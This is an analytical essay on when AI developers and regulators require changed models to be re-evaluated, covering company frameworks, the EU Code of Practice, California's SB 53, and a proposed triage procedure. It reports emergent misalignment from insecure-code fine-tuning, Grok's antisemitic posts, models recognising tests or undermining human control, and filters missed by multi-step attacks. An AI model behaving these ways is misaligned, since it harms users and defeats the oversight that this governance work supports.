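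Google sets alert thresholds for its full tests low enough to give warning before a model reaches a dangerous level and before the next full assessment. It may test more often, or adjust the threshold, if progress is too fast for the existing safety margin. It may also change the threshold after a model has reached it, if Google judges that the model is still far from the dangerous level. That can be right when a test turns out to be too easy, but a company that keeps raising the threshold could use up its safety margin without recording a failure.

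Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025) had only the condition about capability. Google's reason for reassessing was that its earlier justification might no longer hold, and in 2026 it made this a further condition. Read literally, the newer rule is weaker, because a large improvement no longer requires a full assessment if Google believes its earlier reasoning still holds. The practical difference may be small, because even in 2025 Google didn't need to repeat steps of an assessment that was still appropriate.

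### Meta's list of changes

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* is the most specific of these policies about changes that don't alter a model's weights. Meta publishes a preparedness report, its account of a model's risks and safeguards, when significant changes to a released model materially increase its capabilities in a dangerous field. The framework's examples include automated research tools, biological analysis, code execution, agent scaffolds, and new kinds of input or output such as speech or robot control.

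Meta also publishes a report for a significant update that uses substantially more computing resources than the total used for the last version with a report, or that crosses a risk threshold. Unlike Anthropic's effective compute, this measure counts only the resources used, so it doesn't include gains from better algorithms. The clause about capabilities would have to cover those gains.

If a new version is reasonably likely to be more capable in a dangerous field than earlier ones, Meta carries out a preliminary assessment before trying it out on a small percentage of users. If the assessment shows materially higher risk, Meta must add safeguards before the trial begins. A rule that covered only full releases would miss such trials, which can involve millions of people even at 1% of a very large product's users.

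Meta also compares each model with a "reference class" of similar models, including other companies' models, and predicts how it will perform. If the results differ from the prediction, Meta may run more tests during development. Meta has no fixed set of evaluations for every model and chooses them based on the model's abilities and the latest research. This helps a full evaluation keep up with new dangers, but makes versions harder to compare unless some tests stay the same.

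### What each kind of trigger misses

The table shows how the policies apply to four changes like those in the experiments and incidents described earlier. It lists the most direct trigger in each policy, though most of the companies can also order a new assessment at their discretion.

| Policy | Further training | New tools, same weights | Worse behaviour, same capability | Better scaffold built by outsiders |
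|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.2 | Fourfold effective compute, or six months | Counts towards six months | Officer's discretion | Counts towards six months |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | "Significantly more capable", or next Risk Report | Next Risk Report | Next Risk Report; 30 days for a much riskier internal model | Next Risk Report |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Unexpectedly significant gain | Earlier reports no longer apply | Review if safeguards seem to be failing | Reassesses its tests as needed |
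| Google, 2026 | Both conditions met | No specific trigger | Periodic assessment of models capable of stealth | May test more often |
| Meta, version 2 | Much more compute, or a material gain in a dangerous field | Material gain in a dangerous field | Major incident or other material change | Material change in circumstances |

Training compute is a convenient trigger for evaluations because a company usually knows well in advance how large a training run will be and can book testers. It works best for new generations of models. It misses most later changes, since fine-tuning uses little training compute and a new scaffold uses none. Effective compute can in principle reflect any improvement in test scores, but Anthropic planned to track it only during pretraining.

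Re-evaluating on a fixed schedule catches changes that nobody counted, including better public scaffolds and small updates that add up. But if changes come at random times, a six-month rule catches them three months late on average and six months late at worst. A customer can switch to a better scaffold in an afternoon, and Astra's ARC-AGI-3 results show how much that can matter. A fixed schedule is a reasonable backstop for changes made by outsiders, but a poor way to handle a tool that the developer itself is about to release.

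Re-evaluating when measured capability rises is the approach most directly tied to capability thresholds, and it works however the improvement came about. But it depends on running the right tests with good elicitation, and it misses changes in propensity. For example, the version of GPT-4o that researchers trained on insecure code would probably not have scored much higher on any dangerous-capability test. Google partly covers this by periodically reassessing models that have enough stealth and situational awareness to undermine human control, but that excludes less capable models that behave badly.

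### The move from numbers to judgement

Every policy here leaves room for judgement, because judgement can take account of anything, including an incident, a change in behaviour or a worrying combination of small changes. But outsiders can't easily tell when a company has judged wrongly, or whether it made a judgement at all. Anthropic could report that it had missed its deadline by three days because the deadline was a number, but nobody could establish in the same way whether it was late in noticing that a model was "significantly more capable".

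The people who make these decisions work for the company that wants to release the model. OpenAI's leadership can reject the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations. Google's second condition depends on what Google believes. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve each Risk Report. When a full evaluation takes a month and competitors release new models every few weeks, all the pressure is against running another evaluation, though none of this shows that the decisions are bad.

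Anthropic's and Google's commitments on when to re-evaluate have each become weaker in at least one respect. Anthropic gave up its numerical definition of a notable improvement, and Google added a condition that must be met before it reassesses a model. To explain why it avoids detail in general, Anthropic says that AI is developing too quickly for it to specify in advance which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. That is a good argument against fixing the tests years ahead, but a less persuasive one against fixing when to test, since a rule such as "every six months" doesn't depend on knowing what the tests will be.

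Anthropic's newer policy is stronger in other ways. It explicitly covers risky internal models, and its reports have to discuss behaviour and safeguards as well as capability. It also keeps a fixed maximum interval, requiring a Risk Report at least every six months whatever the company thinks of its latest model. About once a year, Anthropic commissions an outside review of whether it followed the policy's main procedures. The reviewers can check that a report came out on time, but they focus on procedure rather than substance, so they may not settle whether Anthropic was right to treat a particular update as minor.

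## When the law requires a changed model to be assessed again

The European Union and California have laws on the most advanced AI models, and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027. The European rules specify in some detail when a developer must assess a changed model again. California's law mainly requires developers to publish their assessments, and lets them decide which changes are large enough for the requirement to apply.

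### The AI Act and its voluntary code

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", meaning large-scale dangers specific to the most capable models. It presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), or individual calculations. The provider, the Act's term for the company that develops such a model and puts it on the European market, must evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

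These duties are binding, but the detailed rules on when to repeat an evaluation are in a voluntary Code of Practice. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a provider that doesn't sign the Code still has to show that it complies with the Act, for instance by comparing its own measures with the Code's. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, may also ask it more questions, including how it has modified a model since release.

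Following the Code isn't conclusive evidence of compliance, but it helps a provider. The Commission focuses on whether signatories keep to the Code, and may take their commitments into account when it sets a fine. It has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, test a model itself, order a recall, and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

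### Light evaluations and full assessments

In *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues divide evaluation into two levels, similar to the light checks and full evaluations described earlier. Throughout a model's life, the provider runs "lighter-touch model evaluations", such as automated tests, at trigger points that it chooses and justifies in its safety framework. These can depend on time, training compute, the stage of development, who has access to the model, inference compute, or affordances (what the model can reach and use, such as tools).

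These light evaluations don't have to meet the Code's quality standards for testing, so a small set of automated tests could be enough. The provider considers the results alongside incident reports and what it learns from monitoring the model in use, then decides whether to look more closely or begin a full assessment.

In a full assessment, the provider identifies the model's systemic risks, analyses each one, and decides whether the risks are acceptable with a safety margin. If they aren't, it adds safeguards and starts again. Under the quality standards, testers have to draw out the model's abilities at least as well as a realistic attacker could, and test the model with the tools and scaffolds that the provider expects people to use. Independent outside evaluators normally have to take part.

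A provider has to complete a full assessment before it first puts a model on the market, and again in certain circumstances afterwards. A repeated full assessment can involve much less new testing than the original, because the provider doesn't have to redo any part of an earlier assessment that is still appropriate. For instance, a provider that adds a voice mode might test again for manipulation but reuse its results on chemical weapons, if it can explain why a voice wouldn't affect them.

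The requirement to test with expected tools can also save work later. If a provider has already tested a model with a code-running tool it plans to add next month, adding the tool may not undermine the assessment.

### When a provider has to update its Model Report

The provider normally gives the AI Office a Model Report by the time a model goes on the market. In it, the provider explains why it considers the risks acceptable, describes the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold, and outlines its plans for developing the model over the next six months. The provider must repeat the full assessment and update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the justification.

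Samwald and colleagues give several examples of such grounds. A condition listed in the report may have occurred. The model's capabilities, propensities or affordances may have changed materially, for instance through further training, new tools or more inference compute. People may be using the model in new ways. The model or a similar one may have been involved in a serious incident or near miss. New evidence may also suggest that the original assessment was wrong, perhaps because evaluation methods have improved.

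These grounds cover a new tool or a larger inference budget, even though neither changes the weights. They also cover worse behaviour without any gain in capability, and can cover a better scaffold built by outsiders if it raises the model's scores far above what the provider measured.

But the rule applies only to systemic risks. The Code names four that every signatory has to consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. A change like the one that made Grok post antisemitic messages would fall under the rule only if it affected one of these or another systemic risk the provider had identified. The Code lists hateful content as a possible risk, but a provider could conclude that its model's hateful posts don't amount to a systemic one.

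The deadline depends on what prompts the update. If a provider learns of a problem after release, it should update the report within a "reasonable" time. If the provider makes a deliberate change that requires an update, it has to finish the full assessment and the new report before releasing the change. For example, if a provider wants to release a much better scaffold than the one it tested, and the improvement undermines the case for accepting the risk of cyberattacks, it has to complete the new assessment and report first.

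The provider itself decides whether a change is material, and deciding that it is can delay a release by weeks. The Code's suggested minimum of 20 business days for most evaluations is longer than the average gap between OpenAI's major releases in 2026. A company releasing at that rate would have to overlap its assessments, reuse earlier results, or decide that many of its changes were not material.

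A fixed schedule limits how far a provider can rely on that judgement. The provider must give the AI Office an updated report on its most capable models on the market at least every six months, again based on a full assessment. No update is needed if the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances haven't changed since the last report, if a more capable model is due in less than a month, or if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" for every systemic risk the provider has identified. These are much the same three exceptions as in OpenAI's framework.

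The exception for unchanged models is narrower than OpenAI's version, which applies if capabilities haven't *materially* changed. But a provider that hasn't changed a model could claim the exception even if outsiders have since built much better scaffolds for it. The provider would still have to update the report once it had reason to think its assessment was inaccurate, but it might take longer to find out without the six-monthly review.

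### "Similarly safe or safer" models

To claim this status for a model, a provider compares it with a "safe reference model", one risk at a time. The reference model must either have been through a full assessment that found its risks acceptable, with a Model Report sent to the AI Office, or have gone on the market before the Code came out in July 2025. The provider must also know the reference model's design, abilities and safeguards well, and have no other reasonable grounds to think the model's risks are unacceptable. The Code assumes that providers know their own models well enough.

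The provider then has to meet three conditions for the new model:

- It doesn't foresee any materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error. The provider may disregard a minor increase in capability that doesn't materially increase the risk.
- It knows of no difference in design, capabilities, propensities, affordances or safeguards that could foreseeably increase the risk materially, and has no other reason to think the risk is higher.

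The provider also has to leave a wide enough safety margin for measurement error and for anything it doesn't know about the reference model.

With this status, the provider doesn't have to use outside evaluators in the full assessment, give independent researchers free access to the model after release, or publish a summary of the Model Report. If the status applies to every identified risk, the provider can also skip the six-monthly updates. But it must still carry out the full assessment before release, write a Model Report justifying the status, and update the report if something undermines its reasons for accepting the risk.

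These conditions are sensible for a smaller or weaker model, but less reassuring for one that has similar benchmark scores and behaves differently. The version of GPT-4o that researchers trained on insecure code might well have met them if its developer hadn't looked for odd answers to unrelated questions. Outside evaluators might have found the problem, but under this status the developer wouldn't have had to involve them.

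Another weakness is that a model can serve as a reference without having had a full assessment under the Code, if it went on sale before July 2025. A provider could then find that a new model is no worse than an old one whose risks nobody has measured properly.

The Code also doesn't make clear whether a model that was exempt from outside evaluation because of this status can become the reference for the next model. If it can, small increases could add up. If six successive models each gained two points, and each gain was treated as minor, the last model would be 12 points above the original reference.

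If a reference model loses its status, the provider has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped.

### When an updated model counts as the same model

The European Commission considers a model's lifecycle to begin with its large pretraining run. It treats anything the same provider later builds on that run as the same model, whether before or after release. Samwald and colleagues likewise treat variants with different fine-tuning, tools or safeguards as versions of one model.

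Product names therefore don't determine whether two products legally count as one model. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 would count as one because they share an underlying model. GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 could be one model or two, depending on whether OpenAI built both on the same pretraining run.

This definition prevents a provider from treating an update as a separate product that its earlier duties don't cover. But it also means the law automatically requires a full assessment only once per pretraining run, before the model first goes on the market. After that, whether an update gets a full assessment depends mostly on whether the provider thinks the change is material.

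The definition also affects deadlines. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to make models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 comply with the Act, and the Commission applies this deadline throughout such a model's life. A provider that keeps improving a model from early 2025 could therefore have two more years to comply than one that started again with a new pretraining run in late 2025.

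Later training can bring a model under the systemic-risk rules for the first time, because providers have to add the computation it uses to the model's running total. If pretraining took 9 × 10^24 FLOP and later reinforcement learning took 2 × 10^24, the total would be 1.1 × 10^25, which is over the threshold. The provider would have to notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that it would.

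### When another company becomes the provider

The Commission treats a company that modifies another company's model as a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its "indicative criterion" is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. The law firm Orrick confirms in *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) that this test doesn't apply to the original provider.

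By a common approximation, training takes six operations per parameter per token. A model with 200 billion parameters, trained on 25 trillion tokens of text, therefore takes 6 × (2 × 10^11) × (2.5 × 10^13), or 3 × 10^25 FLOP, and the one-third threshold is 10^25 FLOP. The table compares this threshold with the compute used for some smaller modifications, assuming the company trains all the weights and goes through its data once.

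| Modification | Tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Share of the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-third threshold | 8.3 trillion | 10^25 | 33% |
| Fine-tuning on a large company dataset | 100 million | 1.2 × 10^20 | 0.0004% |
| Fine-tuning on 6,000 examples of 500 tokens each | 3 million | 3.6 × 10^18 | 0.000012% |
| New scaffold, same weights | None | 0 | 0% |

The company with 100 million tokens would need about 83,000 times as much computation to reach the threshold. The row with 6,000 examples has the same number of examples that Betley and colleagues used to make GPT-4o give misaligned answers, but the length of each example is an assumption.

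If the modifying company doesn't know the original compute and can't estimate it, the Commission uses a fixed threshold instead. For a systemic-risk model, this is a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^24. In this example, a company that didn't know the original compute would face a lower threshold than one that did, but ordinary fine-tuning would still fall far below it.

The test measures only how much training took place. The Commission reasonably expects a modification above the one-third threshold to change a model significantly, but a much smaller one can also have a large effect, as it did on the biology model Evo2-7B. A scaffold involves no training, so it can't reach the threshold however much it improves the results.

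The Commission acknowledges that few modifications may currently meet the criterion and describes the criterion as mainly forward-looking. Even the 15% threshold that Pistillo and Villalobos proposed would exempt almost all fine-tuning.

Because the criterion is only indicative, the Commission might still argue that a small but dangerous modification makes a company a provider. The European Commission's *General FAQ* gives companies some reason to expect otherwise, since it describes using more than a third of the compute as the specific circumstance in which a modifier becomes a provider. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

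If a company passes the threshold, its duties depend on the original model. If that was an ordinary general-purpose model, the company only has to document its own changes and training data and have a copyright policy for those data. A company that changes a systemic-risk model takes on the full duties of risk assessment and has to notify the Commission.

Below the one-third threshold, responsibility for systemic risk stays largely with the original provider. The Commission shifts responsibility above that threshold because the original provider can't reasonably foresee the effects of such a large modification, which implies that it should try to foresee the effects of smaller ones. The Code accordingly requires safeguards that can withstand fine-tuning attacks. If customers fine-tune a model through the original provider's service, that provider may count as the one making the modification,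 because it still controls the weights.

### California and New York

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. The total includes operations the developer later uses for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications. A model that took 8 × 10^25 operations to pretrain would come under the law after another 3 × 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning.

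The developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. If its annual revenue, including affiliates, is above $500 million, it must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A system card can serve as the report.

SB 53 doesn't define "substantially modified", but it requires large developers to explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide when a modification is substantial enough to require a report. Companies could therefore use different criteria, such as a rise in capability, an amount of training, or their own judgement. Smaller developers that pass the compute threshold must also publish a basic report, but they don't have to explain how they define a substantial modification.

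The law requires large developers to comply with their own frameworks and forbids materially false or misleading statements about whether they do, so this differs somewhat from leaving the matter to voluntary policy. The state's Attorney General can seek civil penalties. A precise definition therefore carries more legal risk than a vague one, which may encourage companies to be vague. A developer can also loosen its definition if it publishes the new framework and a justification within 30 days of any material modification.

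The law mostly requires disclosure and doesn't specify any tests. A developer summarises the assessments its own framework calls for, so if the framework calls for only a light check on a modified version, that may be all it has to report. A large developer also sends the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models it uses internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses.

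New York's governor signed amendments to the state's AI safety law in March 2026 that brought its transparency requirements closer to California's, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments* (2026). The amendments also reduced the penalties and the number of developers the law covers. If New York also follows California on modified models, a developer may be able to use one definition for both states. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) includes a section on rulemaking authority, so the state may be able to add detail through regulations.

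### Three ways to define a change

The European and Californian texts rely on different measures of change, and each leaves the first decision to a company.

| Rule | What counts as a change | What has to follow |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code, light evaluations | Reaching a trigger point that the provider has chosen | Automated or other light tests |
| EU Code, Model Report | Anything that materially undermines the reasons for accepting the risk | A full assessment, before release if the change is deliberate |
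| EU guidelines, changes by another company | Training compute above a third of the original | The modifying company takes on a provider's duties |
| California, SB 53 | A substantial modification, as the developer defines it | A published report, no later than release |

Computation is the easiest measure for a regulator to check, though the Commission accepts estimates with a 30% margin of error. In law, computation misses the same kinds of change as it does in developers' policies, and so does capability, which is central to the "similarly safe or safer" comparison. Asking whether the original justification still holds can cover every kind of change, and the AI Office can check the specific conditions listed in the Model Report.

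None of these rules deals well with a small company that downloads an open-weight model and fine-tunes it on a small amount of dangerous data. In Europe the company would normally be far below the one-third threshold. In California it would probably not count as a frontier developer, because the law's definition refers to the computing power the developer itself has used or intends to use. The original developer might have to reassess its model after learning what had happened, but it couldn't recall the copies already downloaded.

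## Choosing between a full evaluation and a light check

Company policies and the law mostly leave the developer to decide whether a change is material. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a template for an imaginary company, lists specific triggers for testing. The company runs light, largely automated tests each time effective compute doubles, after each phase of later training, and before it gives the model new tools or lets new teams use it. It follows the timing rules in the EU's Code of Practice for its full process. METR says it doesn't consider the template state of the art, and it leaves a blank where the company must justify its trigger points.

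The template also lacks a method for turning a list of changes and some test scores into a decision. The six steps below are one such method. They combine company policies, European rules and practices from other industries, and are not any organisation's official procedure.

### A procedure in six steps

1. List what changed. Compare the new configuration with the baseline part by part: weights, system prompt, tools, scaffold, inference compute, safeguards and access. The engineers' description of an update isn't enough, because an update can change things nobody meant to change, as when xAI accidentally brought back old instructions for Grok.
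2. Find the claims in the last full evaluation that relied on the old state.
3. Compare the plausible gain in capability with the remaining safety margin.
4. Run screening tests. These are automated tests of dangerous skills, refusals and behaviour, which the developer runs on both the baseline and the new version.
5. Choose a light check, a full evaluation of the affected risk only, or a full evaluation of everything.
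6. Record who made the decision and what would reverse it.

The second step is easier if the last evaluation report stated its assumptions. A conclusion such as "this model can't carry out a serious cyberattack" depends on assumptions, for instance that the model loses track of a task after an hour, or that a filter blocks requests for malware. The developer marks every assumption that depended on something it has since changed. If the report didn't state its assumptions, the developer has to reconstruct them and should count doubtful ones as affected.

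For the third step, suppose a cybersecurity test has a capability threshold of 80 and the baseline scored 60. (All the scores in these examples are invented.) The developer reserves 4 points for skill that its testers may have failed to draw out and 6 for better techniques that outsiders may develop, so it sets an alert at 70, much as Google sets alert thresholds below its dangerous capability levels. That leaves 10 points for the developer's own changes.

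A change passes if *b* + *u* < *A*, where *b* is the baseline's score, *u* is the highest plausible gain and *A* is the alert. If the baseline scores 60, a change with an estimated gain of 4 points and an upper bound of 7 passes, because the score would be at most 67. A change with an estimated gain of 12 points fails, because the central estimate of 72 is already above the alert. Before testing, the developer can estimate *u* from its own similar past changes, and after the screening tests it can replace that estimate with a measurement. If the developer can't defend any upper bound, the change fails.

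Some changes should fail this step whatever the model's score. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for companies whose models are some way behind the leading ones, lets a company rely on light tests only if its models score low and have had no special training on chemical or biological data. A company that trains a model on such data has to move to more thorough measures, however low the model scores.

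In the fifth step, a light check is enough if automated tests can confirm every claim that the change touched, the highest plausible score for each risk stays below the alert level, and the baseline is still in date. The screening tests then serve as the light check. The developer needs a full evaluation of a risk if its score could reach the alert level, or if an affected claim depended on evidence that automated tests can't replace, such as expert testers' judgement. The developer needs a full evaluation of every risk if it can't explain why the other risks are unaffected.

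The record in the sixth step should name a person, preferably not the one in charge of the product launch. It should also name an event that would reverse the decision, such as a public scaffold that takes the same model above 70. The developer should set the alert and the rules before seeing any results. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warns that decisions may become more ad hoc without predefined thresholds.

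### Four changes worked through

Suppose the baseline is a general chat assistant that can search the web but not run code. The table applies the procedure to four possible changes, again with invented scores.

| Change | Estimated gain (upper bound) | Highest plausible score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited system prompt | 0 (2) | 62 | Light check |
| Customer-service fine-tune | 4 (7) | 67 | Light check, unless refusals get worse |
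| New scaffold with code execution and long runs | 12 (16) | 76 | Full evaluation of the affected risks |
| Months of further reinforcement learning | 5 (9) | 69 | Full evaluation of everything |

The prompt edit asks for shorter answers in a friendlier tone. It teaches the model nothing, so the claims about capability still hold. The claims about behaviour need rechecking, because a model told to be brief may leave out warnings, and one told to be friendly may go along with a hostile user. Automated tests can check for both problems by running the old and new prompts through the same long conversations. If the edit had removed a safety instruction, the developer would have to test the safeguards in full.

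The fine-tune trains the assistant on past conversations with customers. Its score could reach 67, which is below the alert, so the developer doesn't need new expert tests of cyberattacks. However, any change to the weights can weaken refusals or alter behaviour on unrelated subjects, so the light check has to cover both. If the check shows that the share of harmful requests the assistant answers has risen from 1% to 5%, the developer can test the safeguards in full, but adding examples of refusals to the training data and repeating the fine-tune may take less work.

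The new scaffold lets the assistant write and run programs for hours. The central estimate of 72 is past the alert level, so the developer needs a full cybersecurity evaluation with the new scaffold and the largest budget users will have. It also needs new propensity tests, because the assistant can now delete files and contact other computers. It needs new safeguard tests too, because a filter that reads one message at a time may miss an attack spread over many steps. For biology, the developer might rely on screening tests if it can explain why running code doesn't help much with the hardest stages of making a weapon.

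A score above the alert level means that the developer can no longer rely on a light check, but it doesn't mean that the assistant is dangerous. If the full evaluation confirms a score of 72, adding the 10-point reserve gives 82, which is over the threshold. The developer would then need stronger safeguards, or it could release the scaffold with shorter runs that keep the score below 70.

The developer should run a full evaluation even though reinforcement learning adds less to the score than the scaffold does and the highest plausible score is just under the alert threshold. Months of training on varied tasks could affect any claim in the last report, including how often the model recognises a test, and nobody could convincingly explain why a particular risk was unaffected. If the developer has run light checks after each phase of training, as METR's template requires, it can at least anticipate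 the full evaluation and book the expert testers in time.

### Evaluating one risk in full

A full evaluation of one risk keeps strong elicitation, and expert or outside testing where needed, but skips the other risks. This can save several weeks when a change clearly affects one field. The EU's Code allows something similar.

A partial evaluation updates the baseline only for the risk it tests. A developer may therefore have a cybersecurity baseline from October and a biology baseline from June, on different versions of the model, so it needs to keep a dated list of baselines. After several partial evaluations, every risk may have been tested thoroughly, but not all on the same version of the model.

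Changes to a model can interact, so testing each one alone can miss their combined effect. Suppose the baseline scores 60, further training alone adds 4 points, and a code-running scaffold alone adds 5. Adding these gains gives 69, just below the alert threshold. But together the two changes might add 13 points, because the training has taught the model to make good use of long runs. The product would then score 73, above the threshold. The screening tests therefore have to run on the complete version the developer intends to release. They also have to cover every risk, including those the developer doesn't plan to evaluate in full.

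### Small updates that add up

Suppose a developer investigates any rise of 3 points or more, then releases six updates that each add 2 points. If it compares each update with the one before, it never investigates, even though the score rises from 60 to 72 and passes the alert threshold. If it compares each update with the baseline, it investigates at the second update, when the score is 4 points up.

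Increases in effective compute also compound across updates. METR's template for companies behind the frontier requires a full evaluation after a fourfold increase, measured from the last model that had one. If each update multiplies effective compute by 1.5, the total is about 3.4 times the starting level after three updates and 5.1 times after the fourth, which would trigger the evaluation. If the increase were measured from the previous release instead, updates of this size would never trigger one.

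After the second update in the first example triggers an investigation, every later update will trigger one too unless the developer sets a new baseline. The new baseline should come only from a full evaluation of the affected risk, because a light check is too weak to be the basis for further light checks. If the full evaluation confirms a score of 64, the new baseline is 64 and the alert stays at 70, which leaves the developer 6 points for its own changes instead of 10.

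Propensities need extra care because they often have no fixed threshold. Suppose a developer lets each update raise the rate at which a model breaks its rules by up to half, then uses the new rate as the baseline for the next update. A rate of 1% could reach 5.1% after four rounds without the developer breaking its own policy. A fixed upper limit, say 2%, would stop this in the second round.

### Why results need an expiry date

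A baseline can go out of date even if the developer changes nothing, because outsiders build better scaffolds and computing gets cheaper. In the running example, the developer set aside 6 points for such gains. If outside techniques add about 1 point a month to what the same weights can do, the reserve runs out after six months, and the full evaluation should expire then. If someone publishes a scaffold that adds 8 points, the gain exceeds the reserve at once, and the evaluation should expire that day.

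A light check can't extend the date when a full evaluation's result expires. It usually repeats the old tests with the old scaffold, so it shows whether the new version resembles the baseline but not what either could do with the latest techniques. To renew the result, the developer has to rerun the capability tests with the best tools now available. This may be fairly quick if the scores have barely moved.

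METR's two templates treat unchanged models differently. The template for companies behind the frontier sets a six-month limit, as Anthropic's older policy did, while the one based on the EU's Code keeps the Code's exception for unchanged models. The six-month limit makes more sense here, since an expiry date is mainly meant to catch gains that don't come from the developer.

Evaluations of models that learn while in use would need to expire much sooner, or a different approach would be needed altogether. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes the usual sequence as training a model, freezing its weights, evaluating it and then deploying it. If the weights changed with each conversation, the evaluation would describe a version no longer in use.

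An expiry date also needs a consequence, or a busy team can let the date pass without acting. For example, a developer might decide in advance that once a baseline expires, it will release no further updates that rely on that baseline and will limit the riskiest features until it has new results.

### Change control plans for medical software

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more formal way to handle repeated updates to medical devices that use AI. Under its 2024 guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, a manufacturer describes its planned changes in advance, and the FDA reviews them together with the device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application for each.

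A plan has three parts. The description lists the changes, which the FDA recommends limiting to a small number of specific ones that the manufacturer can test. The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the software, test it against pass marks fixed beforehand, and release the update. The impact assessment covers the benefits and risks of each change, how the changes affect one another, and their cumulative effect. The FDA's August 2025 edition of the guidance keeps these three parts.

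The FDA gives the hypothetical example of intensive care software that sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer's plan allows it to retrain the software to reduce false alarms. It can release the retrained version if false alarms fall and the software still detects real emergencies about as often as the original device, within a margin set in advance. In a second version of the example, retraining also enables the software to predict instability before it begins. The manufacturer wants to advertise this, but the plan contains no method for testing predictions, so the manufacturer has to apply again.

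Several of these rules would suit AI developers. The FDA recommends comparing each new version with both the original device and the last modified one. The first comparison catches small changes that add up, and the second shows which update caused a problem. If a change fails its tests and the manufacturer can't fix the problem, the manufacturer records the failure and doesn't release the change.

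The FDA also limits which version of a device can serve as a baseline. Under one common route to market, a manufacturer shows that its device is equivalent to an earlier one. If the earlier device had a change control plan, the manufacturer must compare its device with the version that existed before any changes under the plan. An updated version can serve as the baseline only after the FDA has cleared it in a later application.

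The approach is less suited to an assistant that people can use for almost anything. A device that checks the position of feeding tubes has one purpose and known right answers, and patients don't try to trick it into doing something else. In the intensive-care example, the manufacturer has to apply again because it wants to advertise the new ability. But people can discover and use an assistant's new abilities whether or not the developer mentions them, so a plan for AI models would have to treat any unexpected dangerous skill as a reason to stop.

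The FDA also has powers that no internal plan can reproduce. A manufacturer generally needs a new application to loosen its plan, and it generally can't legally sell a device after departing from the plan. AI developers, by contrast, write and revise their own frameworks. They could get part of the same benefit by having an outside body approve their plans and any later changes.

Of the four example changes, prompt edits and routine fine-tunes fit this approach best, because a developer can list which kinds are permitted and set the tests in advance. A plan could also cover a new scaffold if the full evaluation had already tested long runs with code execution. Months of reinforcement learning don't fit, because nobody can specify beforehand what the model will learn.

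### Safety cases that change with the evidence

A safety case is a structured argument, with supporting evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) says that developers typically prepare one before a major decision, and that safety cases are common in nuclear power and aviation. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) describes the safety case as a document that a system's makers develop from the start of the work until they take the system out of service.

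Keeping a safety case up to date makes the second step much easier. The argument is often drawn as a diagram that links each claim to the evidence for it. Suppose an AI developer claims that attackers can't get serious help from its assistant, and supports this with a low score on hacking tests, an explanation of why the assistant can't run programs, and the results of attacks on its filters. An engineer who wants to add code execution can find it in the diagram and see which claim would lose support.

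The developer can also connect the argument to measurements taken while the system is in use. Denney and Pai (2024) propose this for aviation in *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, using the example of an aircraft that taxis by itself. They derive safety indicators from the safety case and use the measurements to revise the safety case's estimate of the risk. They also outline a formal way to check whether the indicators and the safety case are consistent.

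An AI developer could do something similar with its filters. Suppose its safety case relies on a filter stopping 99% of harmful requests, and a monthly test shows that it now stops 97%, so three times as many get through. If the safety case were linked to the test, the developer would have to revise its risk estimate or repair the filter, even if it had released nothing that month.

The link between measurement and risk is much weaker for AI than for aviation. Aviation regulators can set a limit on the probability of a catastrophic failure per flight hour because they have long records and understand how aircraft fail. The Frontier Model Forum points out that developers of the most advanced AI models lack such records and may face new kinds of failure. An AI developer can measure how often its filter fails, but can only guess how many of those failures would lead to an attack.

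Easy updates can weaken a safety case, because each team that wants to release a change can add a sentence explaining why the argument still holds, until the argument is mostly such sentences. Dated versions would help reviewers see this, and an occasional review of the whole argument by someone who didn't write it would help more. A developer also may not have a complete safety case for every model. Google, for instance, calls for one when a model reaches a critical capability level.

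### Testing everything fully or using triage

The best argument for giving every change a full evaluation is that deciding which changes need one requires a developer to predict what a change will do before testing it properly. Those predictions can be badly wrong, as training on insecure code showed. Screening tests also miss whatever the baseline evaluation missed, and the developer usually judges its own changes.

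Triage is practical because companies would struggle to run a full evaluation after every change. At OpenAI's recent pace, month-long evaluations of its major releases alone would overlap, and prompts and scaffolds change far more often. Specialists in biology or cybersecurity can't easily work on several evaluations at once. Requiring a full evaluation before every change would also delay safety fixes, so a company that found a flaw in its filter would have to leave it unfixed for weeks.

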